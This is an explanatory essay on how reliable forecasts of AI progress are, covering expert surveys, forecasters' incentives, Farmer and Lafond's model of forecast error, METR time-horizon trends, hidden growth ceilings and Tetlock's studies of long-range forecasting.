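Predictions of broad superiority have a much worse record. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions, going back decades, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. Experts' predictions were similar to those of non-experts, and the predictions that had already failed were much like those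 whose dates hadn't yet passed.

Surveys of many experts may be more accurate than individual predictions, but nobody knows yet. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which experts gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050, defined as the ability to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. AI Impacts' respondents now give 2042 for machines that beat people at every task, which is a harder standard, so expectations have risen more than the similar dates suggest.

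Geoffrey Hinton's best-known mistaken forecast was roughly right about a task but wrong about the job. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because neural networks would outperform them within five years, although he allowed that it might take ten. Networks did become very good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals still employ radiologists, who also choose which scans to take, combine them with a patient's history and advise other doctors.

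### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

Only 10% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted replied to its survey. The people who ran it also think that staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues used to find respondents. That would tend to make the survey's forecast dates later. But people who expect little from AI are less likely to make a career of it, which would make the forecast dates earlier. Nobody has measured the two effects well enough to say which is larger.

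Anthropic's staff expect faster AI progress than the American public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study published by the company, found that 91% of its staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their present work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. The staff see unreleased models and use AI for the kind of work it does best. They also chose to work at a company founded on the belief that AI will soon be very powerful, and many own shares in it.

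Laboratory leaders have an even stronger interest. Predicting rapid progress helps them attract researchers and raise money for training runs. This is a reason to look for independent evidence, not to assume they are wrong, since Todd found them only a little too optimistic over the past 18 months. Critics have interests too, including companies built on rival methods. FutureSearch also points out that most famous people in AI don't make specific predictions or keep them up to date, so there is little to score.

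### How much to adjust the forecasts

Forecasters' record so far is a good reason to expect scores on easily checked tests to rise faster than most of them predict, but a much weaker reason to expect neural networks to outperform people in most domains sooner than predicted. Many of the underestimates have the same cause, the success of large language models and then of reasoning models, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent mistakes. Predictions about whole jobs, and about all human work, have more often been too early.

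The LEAP question is also stricter than asking whether neural networks will outperform people in most domains, because it covers every mainly non-physical occupation. A few especially difficult occupations could delay the date by decades. Even if the experts are right about 2050, neural networks could outperform people in most domains much sooner.

Some of the boldest forecasts can soon be checked. Anthropic has predicted that "powerful AI", which Amodei describes as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, will arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to make this prediction precise enough to test and concludes that it is unlikely to come true. The AI Futures Project's forecast can be checked at the end of 2027, unless there is a deliberate slowdown before then.

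## Why do trend forecasts lose value after about five years?

Forecasts that reach into the 2030s are much less reliable than forecasts for next year. "Predicting the future is like looking into fog," Geoffrey Hinton said in an interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI forecasting*. He thinks people can see clearly for perhaps one or two years and have no idea what lies beyond. He said nobody ten years ago would have predicted today's AI.

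Each metre of fog blocks the same share of the light that reaches it. If fog halves the brightness of a car's tail lights every 20 metres, a quarter of the light gets through 40 metres, but less than a thousandth gets through 200. A driver who can clearly see the car ahead at 40 metres may not see it at 200.

Errors in forecasting exponential growth compound in a similar way. If something doubles every year but a forecaster expects it to triple, the forecast is 1.5 times the actual value after one year, nearly eight times after five and about 58 times after ten.

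Hinton used to give a longer limit. An old copy of Wikipedia's *Geoffrey Hinton* quotes him as saying it is "very hard to predict beyond five years" what advances AI will bring. Five years is a reasonable rule of thumb, but researchers who have measured forecasting errors haven't found a sudden drop in accuracy at that point.

### How Farmer and Lafond measured forecasting errors

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer and milk, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They then made 6,391 forecasts from past dates, each using only the previous six years of data and reaching up to 20 years ahead, and compared them with the actual costs.

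They modelled each trend as a random walk with drift. Every year, the logarithm of the cost changes by a steady amount (the drift) plus a random shock. The shocks don't fade, so a bad year leaves all later costs higher than they would have been. The forecaster calculates the average yearly change in the past data and extends it from the latest cost.

Such a forecast can go wrong because new shocks accumulate, or because past shocks gave the forecaster the wrong drift. Together, these produce an expected squared error of

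K²(τ + τ²/m)

K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes used. The first term comes from new shocks and the second from error in the estimated drift. Six yearly observations give five changes, so m is 5. The typical error, which is the square root of the formula, is 1.1K after one year, 3.2K after five and 5.5K after ten.

These are errors in the natural logarithm of the cost, so an error of 0.7 means the forecast is off by about a factor of two. The table applies the formula to three of the technologies, using Farmer and Lafond's estimates of K.

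| Technology | Average fall in cost per year | K | Typical error after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Years until the typical error is tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 10% | 0.15 | 1.2-fold | 1.6-fold | 2.3-fold | 32 |
| Transistors | 39% | 0.24 | 1.3-fold | 2.1-fold | 3.7-fold | 19 |
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 0.83 | 2.5-fold | 14-fold | 94-fold | 4 |

The real errors were about 40% larger on the logarithmic scale, because good and bad years tended to come in runs. Forecasters also have to estimate K from the same few changes, which adds to their uncertainty. Farmer and Lafond account for this by multiplying the squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 when m is 5.

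### Why five years is not a natural limit

In Farmer and Lafond's tests, forecast errors grew smoothly out to 20 years. The formula has a turning point where the forecast horizon in years (τ) equals the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend (m). Beyond that point, error in the estimated trend matters more than new shocks. The turning point falls at five years only because Farmer and Lafond chose to use five past changes. Errors were smaller when they used up to 16.

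Trend forecasts can be useful for much longer than five years if a technology changes slowly and has a long record. Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly changes in solar panel prices to calculate that the panels had only about a 5% chance of costing as much in 2030 as in 2013.

AI is less predictable on both counts. Measurements of time horizons go back only to 2019, and the fastest trend began in 2024. Farmer and Lafond also found that K tends to be larger for technologies that improve faster, and AI time horizons have grown faster than any technology they studied improved.

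Their study may even make forecasting look easier than it is. They left out 13 technologies that showed no clear improvement over the whole period, including nuclear power, whose costs rose, but a forecaster at the time couldn't have known which ones to leave out. They also studied costs, which are easier to measure consistently than mental abilities. At the longest horizons, progress was slightly slower than the trend implied, but they had much less data there and found no significant bias up to 11 years ahead.

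Forecasting AI from the compute developers use instead of from the date might not improve accuracy much, since a similar change made little difference for other technologies. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on how much of a product manufacturers had made. In most cases, both were wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

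### Five more years of doubling

The same set of METR measurements gives a doubling time for the time horizon of 196 days for 2019 to 2025 and 89 days since 2024. Over five years, the slower trend would multiply the time horizon by about 640 and the faster one by about 1.5 million. The two trends differ by a factor of 4.7 after one year and about 2,300 after five.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025. The best model of late 2030 could complete tasks that take a person about 1.7 years of full-time work if the slower trend continues, or about 4,000 years if the faster one does.

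Neither figure should be taken literally. The longest task in METR's suite takes about 30 hours, and nobody could time one person on a 4,000-year task. Organisations do projects of that size by dividing them among many people, so an AI's success would depend on how well it could split up the work, combine the results and catch mistakes. METR's short programming tasks provide little evidence of those skills. The fast trend is also based on only about two years of data, during which developers introduced reasoning models and greatly expanded reinforcement learning. They may not find another improvement of that size every two years.

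The trends are more useful for predicting when AI will reach a given level. Fortune (2025) reports that Hinton used a doubling time of seven months to predict that AI would be able to do month-long software tasks within a few years. Opus 4.5 is five doublings away from tasks that take a working month. Those doublings would take about 15 months on the fast trend and 32 on the slow one, so the predicted dates are less than a year and a half apart.

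The two trends reach tasks that take a working year about two and a half years apart, but even the slower one reaches them in under five years. So a forecaster who is very unsure how capable AI will be in 2030 can be fairly confident that it will pass a nearer target, as long as neither trend breaks.

### Why a coming limit is hard to see

A trend can be close to breaking with little sign of it in the data. In logistic growth, a quantity x grows at a proportional rate of r(1 − x/C), where r is the initial growth rate and C is the ceiling. When x reaches a tenth of the ceiling, this rate has fallen by only a tenth.

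Suppose that time horizons follow a logistic curve and double every four months at first.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Doubling time implied by current growth | When this happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 months | 14 months before reaching a tenth |
| 10% | 4.4 months | – |
| 25% | 5.3 months | 6 months after |
| 50% | 8 months | 13 months after |
| 75% | 16 months | 19 months after |
| 90% | 40 months | 25 months after |

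When a trend reaches a tenth of its ceiling, its doubling time is only 10% longer than at the start. Measurements of AI aren't precise enough to detect that slowdown. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell by about 18%, from 109 days to 89, when METR changed its test tasks. Yet growth would almost stop within about two years of reaching a tenth of the ceiling.

Fitting a logistic curve to early data doesn't solve the problem, because very different ceilings produce nearly the same growth so far. The latest tenfold increase would have taken 13.8 months if the ceiling were ten times the present level, and 13.3 months if it were a hundred times. A small change in the estimated starting growth rate would hide this difference of about two weeks.

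It would be better evidence of a limit if doubling times lengthened on several unrelated tests while compute kept growing. But in this example, the doubling time is a third longer only at a quarter of the ceiling, and 19 months later growth has fallen to a tenth of its original rate. The warning would come too late to help anyone who had made a five-year forecast.

Sceptics should be cautious for the same reason. If a limit is hard to see when it is near, a few disappointing models aren't good evidence that progress has reached one. Smooth exponential growth so far is compatible with a limit just ahead, a limit far above human performance or no limit at all.

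### What could change the trend

Even without a fundamental limit, the causes of past progress could change within five years. A five-year forecast made in December 2026 runs to the end of 2031, but growth in training compute may have to slow from about 2029. Progress could instead speed up if AI companies automate more of their research.

A possible slowdown and a possible speedup both make a five-year forecast more uncertain. If time horizons keep doubling every 196 days, they will grow about 640-fold in five years. If the pace halved after the first two years, they would grow only about 92-fold, and if it doubled, about 31,000-fold. A forecaster who thought these two changes equally likely could reasonably keep the old trend as a central estimate, but would need a far wider range around it than the trend's past fluctuations suggest.

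A longer forecast also leaves more time for something to end the trend. If there were a 10% chance of that each year, the trend would have a 59% chance of lasting five years and a 35% chance of lasting ten. The true yearly chance is unknown, but if it is constant, the trend's chance of surviving declines gradually.

### What studies of experts found

Some support for the five-year rule comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent two decades collecting experts' political and economic forecasts. According to an article he co-wrote, quoted by Farnam Street, most experts predicting events five years ahead do only marginally better than "dart-throwing chimps".

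Tetlock's data don't firmly establish that forecasts lose their value after about five years. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) re-examined the results in Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Most of the forecasts the book called long-term looked three to five years ahead, and only a few ten-year forecasts had come due. Accuracy did fall towards chance at about five years, but by less than Muehlhauser had assumed.

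Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) have since tested longer forecasts in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. They scored predictions made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would get nuclear weapons and which borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy fell as the forecasts looked further ahead, and it fell faster on subjects where expertise hadn't helped with the shorter forecasts. They write that Tetlock's 2005 book never showed that forecasting beyond three or five years is futile, because it had no direct data on the question.

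The new study is small, and its forecasters had little time to think. They also had a good chance of success, because the study included only subjects in which fewer than a quarter of the outcomes changed over 25 years. The study is therefore better evidence that some long-range forecasts work than that forecasts of AI do.

Muehlhauser hoped to learn more from older long-range forecasting exercises, but most couldn't be scored. Many forecasts were vague, few gave probabilities, and organisers seldom planned to check the results. For example, a 1964 forecast was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count. People now have similar arguments over what counts as AGI.

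Most of the exercises also lacked a simple baseline, such as extending the existing trend, so a high success rate might only mean that the questions were easy. For the same reason, a low success rate doesn't show that forecasting is impossible. Fye and colleagues concluded in 2013 that long-term technology forecasts did worse than random guesses, but Muehlhauser didn't find their model of random guessing convincing.

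Two of the precise forecasts he lists were close. A 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. A 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million in 2000, and the actual level was about 370. But a 1967 forecast had installed power in the European Economic Community growing a hundredfold between 1970 and 2000, to 370,000 megawatts. The figures make sense only for nuclear power, and the whole world had only about 350,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity in 2000.

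Three hand-picked examples are weak evidence, as Muehlhauser himself warns about arguments of this kind. But they fit Farmer and Lafond's results, in which only slow trends stayed predictable for decades.

### How far ahead AI trends are useful

What a forecaster is trying to predict also matters. According to Robinson's *U of T's Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton said around 2016 that networks with more than about a billion connection strengths were hard to train, and that developers would manage a trillion within five years. In January 2021 Google researchers described a network with 1.6 trillion, though it used only a small part of them for each token. The largest networks that used all their connections for every token had about half a trillion by the end of that year. Hinton's forecast of a thousandfold increase was therefore off by a factor of two at most.

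He was less accurate about what networks would be able to do. In the same interview, he said it might be a very long time before computers understood jokes as well as people do. Google's PaLM model could explain many jokes by 2022, although that isn't the same as matching people. His forecast about radiologists, also from 2016, set too early a date. CEOInterviews reports that he now blames the error on not fully understanding what radiologists do and not allowing for how much demand for healthcare can grow.

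Forecasts of compute can be useful for several years because the size of networks depends on chips and money, which companies plan years ahead. Many of the data centres for 2028 are already under construction or in planning. Forecasts of abilities lose value sooner because abilities depend on methods that nobody has invented yet. The effect on jobs depends on those methods and also on how people respond.

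Suppose a forecast of a model's abilities stops being useful once reasonable versions of it differ by a factor of ten. METR's slow and fast trends for time horizons differ by roughly that much after about a year and a half. By Farmer and Lafond's formula, the typical error in a cost forecast takes about four years to grow that large for DNA sequencing and 19 years for transistors.

The comparison is loose, because a gap between two trends isn't the same as a typical error, and a gap in levels exaggerates the disagreement about dates. Still, a year and a half is close to the one or two years that Hinton now gives, and well short of his earlier five. A forecast of abilities in 2031 based on AI trends should allow for both a stall and further acceleration, and will probably need revising long before then.
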